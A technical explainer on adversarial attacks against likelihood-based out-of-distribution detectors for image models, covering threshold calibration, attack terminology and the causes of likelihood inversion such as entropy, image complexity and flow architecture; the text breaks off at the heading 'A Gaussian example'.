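# Can adversarial perturbations fool likelihood-based out-of-distribution detectors?

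## How does a likelihood-based detector work, and what counts as fooling it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source than a system's training data. An ordinary classifier has no label for "none of the above", so a network trained only on road signs will label a photograph of a mailbox as a road sign, sometimes with high confidence. Engineers can put a detector in front of the classifier to reject such inputs. A likelihood-based detector uses a generative model, which is trained to model the distribution of normal data, and rejects every input to which the model assigns a low likelihood (the model's probability density at that input, usually given as a logarithm).

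An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning system make a mistake. Whether such perturbations can fool a likelihood-based detector depends on what the detector calculates and on what "fool" means, since researchers have used the word in several ways.

These detectors are in current use. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes one in a benchmark on recordings of brain activity. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes another, which protects intrusion-detection models for energy systems from people who try to copy the models by sending artificial queries. The detector flags any query whose likelihood falls below the range set by legitimate queries.

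### From a density to a decision

A likelihood-based detector uses a density model fitted to the training data. The standard way to fit a model with parameters θ, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe it in *Machine Learning*, is to minimize the average of −log p_θ(x) over the training examples. (Some newer models, including diffusion models, train on a different objective and yield a likelihood afterwards.) The detector gives a new input x the score s(x) = log p_θ(x) and rejects x if the score falls below a threshold τ. This rule relies on what *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes as the usual assumption, that in-distribution inputs (those from the same source as the training data) receive higher likelihoods than OOD inputs. For some pairs of datasets the order is reversed, a failure called likelihood inversion.

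The threshold τ is set using only normal data. Suppose an engineer keeps 1,000 normal images out of training, scores them, and sets τ at the 5th percentile, so that 50 of them score below it. A new image from the same source has a score drawn from the same distribution, so it has about a 5% chance of falling below τ and being rejected, which is the false-alarm rate. The rate is about 5% even if the model fits the data badly, because τ is a percentile of that model's own scores.

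Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, gave this an exact form. With held-out inputs X₁, …, Xₙ, the p-value of a new input is

$$\hat u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If 30 of 999 held-out images score no higher than the new one, the p-value is 31/1000, or 0.031, and a detector working at the 5% level rejects the new image. For an in-distribution input, the chance of a p-value at or below t is at most t. That chance is averaged over random draws of both the held-out set and the new input, so an unlucky held-out set can cause too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use. A larger held-out set reduces this problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applies an inequality to OOD scores that bounds the gap between the observed distribution of n held-out scores and the true one. With probability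 at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n), which is 1.9 percentage points for 5,000 images and δ = 0.05.

The held-out set also has to be free of outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that outliers in this set usually make the detector reject too few inputs. Their low scores lower the threshold, so the detector misses real outliers. If they score higher than normal data, as they would under likelihood inversion, they can instead raise the false-alarm rate.

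None of this applies to OOD inputs. The miss rate, or the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, depends on their scores, and normal data carry no information about those scores. Bomatter and colleagues state formally that the miss rate cannot be controlled without some assumption about how the OOD distribution relates to the normal one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites related theorems showing that OOD detection is not learnable in general when the distributions can be arbitrary.

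Researchers who have OOD test data usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random in-distribution input above a random OOD input, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two in-distribution inputs score −10 and −14 and two OOD inputs score −12 and −20, the in-distribution input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

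Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.105 for the log-likelihood of a model trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested against SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View). When the datasets were swapped, the AUROC was 0.980. An engineer could have set both detectors to the same 5% false-alarm rate and been unable to tell from the held-out scores which one was worse than chance. Even a good AUROC doesn't show how well a detector works at the single threshold it uses, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold.

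### How each kind of model computes its score

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an input x into a code z of the same size, and training shapes f so that the codes of normal data follow a standard normal distribution. The likelihood follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of the normal distribution at the code. The second measures how much f stretches the space around x. In one dimension, if f(x) = 2x, the density at x is twice the normal density at 2x. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) writes the map in the opposite direction, from code to input, so its formula has a minus sign before the second term.

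Determinants of large matrices take a lot of computation, so the flows RealNVP and Glow are designed to have determinants that are easy to compute. Each coupling layer leaves one part of the values unchanged and rescales and shifts the rest by amounts that depend only on the unchanged part. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. An attacker can raise the score either by moving the code towards the centre of the normal distribution or by moving the input to a place where f stretches space more.

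Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN put the values of an input in order and predict each from the ones before it. The likelihood is the product of these conditional probabilities, or, in logarithms,

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an input as a distribution q(z|x) over short codes and decodes a sample from it into a reconstruction. Its exact likelihood would require an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach. Detectors use the evidence lower bound (ELBO) in its place, which Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, write as

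$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \le \log p(x)$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that deviate from the fixed distribution p(z). The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood grows as the encoder's estimate of the code gets worse. A low ELBO is therefore weak evidence of a low likelihood, and a perturbation that worsens this estimate can lower the score while barely changing the likelihood.

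Diffusion models learn to turn noise into data by removing the noise a little at a time. The process is random, but there is a deterministic equation, the probability flow ODE, whose solutions have the same distribution at every moment. Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, compute the likelihood of an image x₀ by following this equation from the image at time 0 to pure noise x₁ at time 1:

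$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_1(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot \tilde f_\theta(x_t, t)\, dt$$

Here f̃ is the velocity along the path, and its divergence ∇·f̃ is the rate at which the flow expands volume. The integral therefore replaces the determinant term in an ordinary flow. The EEG benchmark and *FlowGuard* both use flow-matching models, which learn a velocity directly and rely on the same kind of formula.

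Computing the divergence exactly takes about as many evaluations as the image has values, so Arvinte and colleagues estimate it from a single random vector. To limit the computation their attacks need, they solve the equation in 21 steps while attacking and in 1,001 steps when scoring the result. The likelihood of a diffusion model is thus a numerical estimate, and an attack on the 21-step estimate succeeds only if the gain persists in the 1,001-step estimate.

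Log-likelihoods grow with the size of the input, so many authors convert them to bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values D. A lower score means the input is more likely. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and Pope and colleagues report an average of 3.4 bits per dimension for Glow on unperturbed test images, or about 10,400 bits per image. A model that gave all 256 levels of every value equal probability would score 8. Dividing by D makes large differences look small. Two images that differ by 0.1 bits per dimension differ by 307 bits in total, a factor of 2³⁰⁷ in density. Arvinte and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by D without reversing its sign, so in their results a higher score means the input is more likely.

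### The attacker's budget and the two directions of attack

Attack experiments limit the perturbation δ to a budget ε in a stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each value, and an ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. With 3,072 values on a scale of 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets every value move by 8, for an ℓ2 length of up to 443. Moving a single value by 8 would use up an ℓ2 budget of 8. Papers also use different scales. Arvinte and colleagues perturb test images with a budget of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is nearly 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

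The standard attack is projected gradient ascent. The attacker computes the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input, moves every value a small step α in the direction that raises the score, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x^{(t)})\big)$$

Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign turns ascent into descent, which lowers the score. The method finds good perturbations but not necessarily the best ones, so a failed attack does not prove that a detector is safe. Proving safety requires a certificate, which is a proven bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget.

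*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two directions of attack with a self-driving car. In one, an attacker perturbs a picture of a mailbox until the detector accepts it, and the classifier behind the detector labels it a stop sign. In the other, the attacker perturbs a real stop sign until the detector rejects it, and the car does not take the correct action. The paper's detectors use a classifier's outputs, not likelihoods, but the same definitions apply to likelihood-based detectors. An into-distribution attack raises the score of an OOD input so that the detector accepts it, and a false-alarm attack lowers the score of an in-distribution input so that the detector rejects it.

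The names in the literature conflict, and one phrase has opposite meanings in two of the main papers.

| What the attacker does | Term used here | Pope and colleagues | Condessa and Kolter | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the likelihood or other score of an OOD input | into-distribution attack | out-of-distribution attack | into-distribution attack | outlier attack |
| Lowers the likelihood or other score of an in-distribution input | false-alarm attack | in-distribution attack | out-of-distribution attack | inlier attack |

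Pope and colleagues name an attack after where the input starts, while Condessa and Kolter name it after where the input ends up. Readers therefore have to check which convention a defence against "out-of-distribution attacks" follows.

Chen and colleagues combine the two directions in a single measure of error. For in-distribution inputs from P and OOD inputs from Q, it is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[x+\delta \text{ rejected}] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[x+\delta \text{ accepted}]\Big)$$

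An input counts as an error if any perturbation within the budget produces the wrong decision. The 5% false-alarm rate no longer holds under this definition, because it applies to fresh draws from the normal source and a perturbed image is not one. Every normal image whose score is close enough to τ for the attacker to push it below τ now counts as an error too.

By this standard, an attack fools a detector only if it moves the score across the threshold. Pope and colleagues and Arvinte and colleagues report likelihoods without setting a threshold, so a change in those likelihoods does not by itself show that a detector was fooled. The perturbation must also be small enough to leave the image's meaning and true source unchanged, as Chen and colleagues require. An attacker allowed large enough changes could turn the mailbox into a stop sign, and a detector would be right to accept the result.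 Similarly, when maximising the likelihood produced a meaningful image in some of their attacks, Arvinte and colleagues took it as what a robust estimator should produce.

### Attacks on the detector and attacks on the classifier

*Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), separates problems that are easily confused. Here f is the classifier and g is the detector. With natural OOD inputs, there is no attacker, and only g(x) has to be correct. With perturbed OOD inputs, g(x + δ) has to be correct for every perturbation δ within the budget. But much of the literature on adversarial examples concerns in-distribution inputs that an attacker has perturbed to make f(x + δ) differ from f(x), without considering g.

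A detector that succeeds on one of these problems may still fail on the others. It may reject every unmodified house-number image but accept one after a perturbation. It may also flag most images perturbed to mislead a classifier, but the attacker who made them was not trying to evade the detector. The relevant test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector.

It is also debatable whether a detector should flag an attack on the classifier. Karunanayake and colleagues see practical value in one mechanism that handles both OOD inputs and adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues argue that a normal image with a small perturbation aimed at the classifier is still in-distribution, so a detector that accepts it is correct and the error is the classifier's.

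## When and why does likelihood rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones?

In likelihood inversion, OOD inputs receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, so a detector fails even without an attacker. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported this in flows, VAEs and autoregressive models. The result was puzzling because a density has to integrate to one, so raising it on the training data should leave less for everything else.

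### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one small Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing. They then tested each model on new images from its training dataset and on images of the same size from a different dataset. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. The Fashion-MNIST model averaged 2.96 on clothing and 1.83 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so both models assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. The gaps amount to about 3,300 bits per image for the colour pair and 880 for the greyscale pair. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted upwards for the unfamiliar images, so a few outliers could not account for the averages.

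Blank images received the highest likelihoods of all. A plain mid-grey square scored 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, and an all-black image scored 0.34 under the Fashion-MNIST model. Random noise scored 15.8 and 8.7 under the same models, so either detector would have rejected it easily.

Whether the inversion occurs depends on the training dataset. Glow trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. Glow trained on ImageNet (a large collection of web photographs) gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10. The inversion disappeared when the training and unfamiliar datasets switched roles, as a model trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10, and a model trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to Fashion-MNIST.

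Nalisnick and colleagues also tried to find which part of the model was responsible. In Glow, the codes of SVHN images had a slightly lower density than those of CIFAR-10 images, as they should, but the volume term more than offset the difference. They then rebuilt Glow so that the volume term was the same for every input, and SVHN images still received higher likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the result. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN images had higher likelihoods throughout training.

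### A defect in SVHN

Much of this evidence rests on SVHN, whose official training and test images do not come from the same distribution. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found this by measuring the Fréchet Inception Distance between random sets of 10,000 images. This distance compares the features that a pretrained classifier extracts from each set. It was 3.3 between two separate sets of SVHN training images, but 16.7 between a training set and a test set. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. When they shuffled all the SVHN images together and split them again, both SVHN distances were 3.3.

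The official test images are also easier to model. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on the official training images gave higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images. After the reshuffle, the training images had slightly higher likelihoods, as is usual.

This distorts comparisons in both directions. Nalisnick and colleagues used the SVHN test images as their OOD data, and these unusually easy images probably widened the gap. In the reverse comparison, the same images are in-distribution and probably raise the AUROC of models trained on SVHN. Xiao and colleagues trained their models only on SVHN, so their results do not show how much the gap would shrink for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

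Inversion also occurs with datasets other than SVHN. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it against eleven other sets of images. The AUROC was 0.083 for SVHN and even lower for plain colours (0.024), Fashion-MNIST (0.010), MNIST (0.001) and the handwritten characters of Omniglot (0.001). Five sets of more detailed images, including faces and traffic signs, gave values between 0.58 and 0.66, so their likelihoods were not inverted but were of little use for detection. Only random noise gave a perfect 1.000. PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, produced much the same pattern.

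### Inversion in current models

Two 2026 papers report likelihood results for a wider range of models. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon tested Glow and a residual flow, which has no coupling layers and is invertible because its residual networks are constrained. Bomatter and colleagues tested flow-matching models. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood, where values below 0.5 mean inversion.

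| Trained on | Tested against | Residual flow, Kim and Yoon | Glow, Kim and Yoon | Flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.514 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.741 | 0.728 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.736 | – |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
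| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Inversion on SVHN is as strong as it was in 2018. Kim and Yoon found no inversion on the other classic pair, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, although they list it among the recognised failures. This may be because they enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times.

Image resizing can decide such comparisons. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector that uses a score other than the likelihood. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images instead. Enlarging blurred the images, and the detector was detecting the blur.

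Bomatter and colleagues also ran a test that keeps the content of the images fixed, using their CIFAR-10 model to score CIFAR-10 test images after 19 kinds of artificial damage. Ideally, the damaged images would have scored lower than the clean ones. The AUROC was 1.00 for three kinds of added noise and for impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, but only 0.20 to 0.26 for four kinds of blur and 0.19 for changes in contrast. In most comparisons, then, the model assigned a blurred image a higher likelihood than a clean one. Peculiarities of SVHN can't explain this result, since the test used only CIFAR-10 images.

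Diffusion models can also give unfamiliar inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that a diffusion model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher likelihoods to MNIST than to Fashion-MNIST, and they saw similar failures on colour images.

### The entropy explanation

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, proposed an explanation based on how varied each dataset is. Let P be the in-distribution source, Q the OOD source and p_θ the density of the model P_θ. The entropy H(Q) is the average of −log q(x) over samples from Q, where q is the density of Q itself. It is low when the data have little variety. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits the average log-likelihood of OOD data into two parts:

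$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{q(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log q(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

The same steps work for P. Subtracting one result from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

A detector needs this gap to be positive. KL(Q‖P_θ) measures how badly the model fits the OOD data, so it increases the gap. But if the OOD data are much less varied than the training data, H(Q) − H(P) is a large negative number and can outweigh the KL term.

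Likelihood can rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones even when the model is perfect. Suppose the familiar data follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution P, which the model P_θ matches exactly, and the unfamiliar data follow a normal distribution Q with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. Then KL(Q‖P_θ) is 1.81 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and the entropy of Q is 2.30 nats lower than that of P. The average log-likelihood of samples from P minus that of samples from Q is therefore about −0.5 nats, so samples from Q score higher on average. With 3,072 independent values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, the difference grows to about −1,520 nats.

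The 2018 figures allow a rough estimate for real images. A Glow model trained on SVHN needed 2.06 bits per dimension for SVHN test images. The entropy of any data is at most the average number of bits a model needs for them, so the entropy of these images is no more than 2.06. The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.39 for the same images, so at least 0.33 of that, or about 1,000 bits per image, must be divergence. The likelihood therefore contains strong evidence that the house numbers are foreign, but SVHN's entropy is so low that the total is still below the 3.46 bits the model needed for CIFAR-10. That figure cannot be split in the same way, because the true entropy of CIFAR-10 is unknown. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem list the difficulty of estimating entropy in high dimensions as the main obstacle to testing their account.

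An inverted average doesn't guarantee that most individual comparisons are inverted. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem deal with this using Chebyshev's inequality. Let Z be the log-likelihood of a random OOD input minus that of a random in-distribution input, with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

$$\Pr(Z > 0) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

If the mean is four times the standard deviation, at least 15 out of 16 random pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is at most 0.0625.

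### The noise experiment

If low entropy causes inversion, raising the entropy of the OOD data should remove it. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. As they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.001 to 0.02, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the AUROC rose steadily. It approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, or roughly 2.5 of the 256 grey levels.

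They also proved a lower bound on the gap after adding noise. For images with d values and noise with standard deviation σ, the gap is at least

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{\frac{2}{d}H(Q)} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy images, and it grows with σ. The bound leaves out the divergence between the noisy images and the model, which is never negative and could only widen the gap.

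The outcome of the experiment was close to inevitable. At 8-bit precision, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of 3.4 bits per value, and no model can average fewer bits than that on images that contain such noise. Glow uses about 3.46 bits per value on CIFAR-10, so the two sets of scores have to meet at around this noise level. The minimum is only 0.08 bits at a standard deviation of 0.001, and 4.4 bits at 0.02. The experiment shows how strongly likelihood reacts to faint noise, but it can't establish what caused the original inversion, because every density model would have to react this way.

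Earlier work cited by Kim and Yoon helps rule out a simpler explanation, that the scores fell because noise destroyed the images' content. In that work, turning OOD images into constant ones, which destroys their content completely, made inversion worse.

A further experiment by Kim and Yoon counts against entropy as a full explanation. They tested Glow models trained separately on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, using pure Gaussian noise of varying strength as the OOD data. They regard CelebA and CIFAR-10 as having comparable entropy, so if entropy were the only factor, the models trained on those two datasets should have behaved alike. Instead, the CelebA model's AUROC rose at low noise levels, much as the SVHN model's did. Kim and Yoon conclude that the divergence term, which their theory leaves uncontrolled, must also matter.

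### High density without probability

Another puzzle is that models never seem to generate the OOD images to which they assign high likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to OOD images.

The two facts are consistent because a likelihood is a density, and the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how far apart density and probability can be. Its log-density is

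$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2}$$

At the origin the second term is zero. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072 and the second term is close to −1,536. The log-likelihood is therefore about 1,536 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55 from the origin. The chance of a sample falling within half that distance is less than 10⁻⁴²⁴, because that region has so little volume compared with the shell.

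The typical set is the region that holds nearly all the probability. In 2019 Nalisnick and several of the same colleagues argued that OOD images can lie outside it and still have a high density. A detector that rejects only low likelihoods would accept these images. It would also accept the single most likely point, even though samples almost never fall near it.

The Gaussian example doesn't show that SVHN images lie in such a region. If their codes in Glow were close to the origin, they would have a higher density than the codes of CIFAR-10 images, but Nalisnick and colleagues had found a slightly lower one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath raised a broader objection in 2021. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe it, the typical-set account requires OOD images to be possible, though very rare, samples from the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues assume that they are not, in which case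 an accurate model would give them almost no density. They therefore see inversion as mostly a sign that the model is wrong.

### Image complexity

Serrà and colleagues noticed that the datasets with the highest likelihoods also had the simplest images. They measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. Across all their datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST.

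The same bias appears within a single dataset. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images with the highest likelihoods under their CIFAR-10 model were simple pictures with constant backgrounds, some of them from CIFAR-10 itself.

Serrà and colleagues also tried to change complexity directly. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in blocks of increasing size and enlarged the results to the original size. The likelihood rose at every step, from pure noise to a single plain colour. But averaging also pulls pixel values towards mid-grey, so the experiment changed contrast along with complexity. For noise spread evenly over the 256 levels, the standard deviation of pixel values falls from about 74 to 37 after averaging over 2 × 2 blocks, and to about 2 after averaging over a whole image.

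Nalisnick and colleagues had offered an explanation based on contrast. They approximated the log-likelihood by a second-order expansion around the average image, assuming that both datasets have the same average. For their constant-volume Glow, this approximation predicts that the dataset with the smaller pixel variance gets the higher likelihood, whatever parameters the model has learned. SVHN has roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. Moving the pixel values of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, as the theory predicts.

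Two of Serrà and colleagues' artificial datasets help to separate the two explanations. In one, every value in the image is random. In the other, each image is a single random colour. Any given pixel has the same variance in both, because its values are spread evenly over the full range in each case. Yet Glow gave the plain colours some of the highest likelihoods and the noise the lowest, with AUROCs of 0.024 and 1.000. Pixel variance cannot explain this difference, but complexity can. (Nalisnick and colleagues derived their formula only for the constant-volume model, so the comparison doesn't refute it there.)

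Complexity doesn't fully explain which images get high likelihoods. Serrà and colleagues concluded that compressed size would detect OOD images about as well as likelihood does. This holds for SVHN, where the AUROC is 0.077 for compressed size and 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. For traffic signs, the figures are 0.356 and 0.609. Traffic signs tended to compress better than CIFAR-10 images but get lower likelihoods from Glow, the opposite of what complexity alone would predict. The same is true of CelebA faces, with AUROCs of 0.414 and 0.621. Glow had evidently learned something about CIFAR-10 that a general-purpose compressor doesn't capture, though not enough to be a useful detector.

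### How flows predict pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the networks for a reason why simple images score well. If a is the part of an image that a coupling layer leaves unchanged, the layer turns the other part, b, into

$$b' = \big(b + t(a)\big)\, e^{s(a)}$$

The layer adds the sum of the values s(a) to the log-likelihood, so a larger scale gives a higher score. But a large scale also magnifies what remains of b after the shift, and large codes have a low density under the Gaussian. The layer can use a large scale without this penalty only if −t(a) closely predicts b. When the typical prediction error falls by half, the layer can double the scale, which adds one bit per value to the log-likelihood. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the 2018 experiments was 1.07 bits per value, about what a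 flow would gain by predicting the pixels of SVHN's house numbers with half the error it makes on CIFAR-10.

Pixels are easy to predict when their neighbours have the same colour, whatever the picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP model on Fashion-MNIST with a checkerboard mask, so that each hidden pixel had visible neighbours. The model predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, despite having no digits in its training data. Its scale term, s, was largest in the background and other large patches of one colour. Simple images contain more such patches, which offers a possible explanation for why they receive higher likelihoods.

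Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the chessboard with masks that hide the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted the hidden half of a digit poorly, as expected, but the second and third layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, even though the model had been trained only on clothing. They found that each layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other half, where the next layer could use it. They call this coupling-layer co-adaptation. It lets a flow predict images unrelated to its training data accurately, and so assign them high likelihoods.

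When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated the two, so the flows were capable of doing better. Ordinary training doesn't include this objective. Many different densities fit the training images equally well, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the architecture determines which one the model learns. In their experiments, the flows tended to learn densities that are high on all smooth, structured images.

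Coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because the residual flow in the table has none and shows the strongest inversion on SVHN of the three models. PixelCNN, which predicts each value from earlier ones, shows the inversion too. The evidence fits the general claim that these models score images by local predictability, with little effect from what the images show, better than it fits the specific mechanism of co-adaptation. Kirichenko and colleagues studied coupling-layer flows and only hypothesized that their conclusions extend to other kinds.

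### Intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues use intrinsic dimension to explain how a model can fit its training data well and still give a high density to data it will never generate. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary around a given point. In three-dimensional space, it is 1 for points on a curve and 2 for points on a sheet.

They illustrate the idea with a model that mixes two Gaussians in three dimensions. One represents the training data and is shaped like a sheet, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a tiny η in the third. The other represents OOD data and is shaped like a needle, with σ in one direction and η in the other two. The model gives the needle a total probability of w and the sheet the rest. The density at the centre of the needle, divided by the density at the centre of the sheet, is

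$$\frac{w\,\sigma}{(1-w)\,\eta}$$

If σ = 1, η = 10⁻⁷ and w = 10⁻⁶, the density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle. The needle's volume is so small that even a high density gives it almost no probability.

The example also shows why ordinary training would not remove the needle. Giving the needle probability w lowers each training image's log-likelihood by only −log(1 − w), about a millionth of a nat. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on its training objective and still be badly wrong on a thin set of images elsewhere.

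This account explains why inversion occurs only when the OOD data are simpler than the training data. Simpler data can have a high density while containing almost no total probability. If the OOD data have a higher intrinsic dimension than the training data, they fill more volume, and a high density over that volume would add up to a substantial probability. The model would then generate such images, which it doesn't do in practice.

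The account doesn't explain why the thin regions of high density contain house numbers, when they could lie anywhere. Kamkari and colleagues leave that to the work on flow architectures and describe their explanation as complementary to it. They hypothesize that diffusion models have similar biases.

### Which explanations conflict

Most of these explanations describe the same failure at different levels. The entropy formula is an identity, so it holds whenever its terms are finite, whatever causes the inversion. Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, and compressed size is a rough counterpart for a single image. Local prediction explains how a network comes to give simple images high likelihoods, and intrinsic dimension explains why this barely worsens its training loss.

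The disagreement is over whether a perfect model would still produce inversions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say it could, and the one-dimensional example above shows this for distributions that overlap. They note that Le Lan and Dinh reach the same conclusion by changing how the data are represented, but they accept that the argument fails without overlap. If a perfect model of P gives no probability to the region where Q lies, KL(Q‖P_θ) is infinite, and OOD inputs should score far below everything else. Since this doesn't happen in practice, they conclude that model error may be part of the problem.

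The reason probably differs from case to case. Even an excellent model of CIFAR-10 might rank a slightly blurred photograph of a dog above a sharp one, because the blurred photograph could easily have been in the dataset. But a close-up of a house number, like those in SVHN, almost certainly could not have been in CIFAR-10, so a model that gives it a high density has learned the wrong distribution in that region. Most of this research relies on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, which is therefore better evidence of errors in trained models than of a limit on likelihood itself.

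## Can a perturbation make the detector accept an unfamiliar input?

A detector trained on CIFAR-10 accepts most images of house numbers because of likelihood inversion, so an attacker rarely needs to perturb one. Perturbations matter for OOD inputs that the detector rejects, such as random noise, and the question is how small a change will make the detector accept one.

### A Gaussian example

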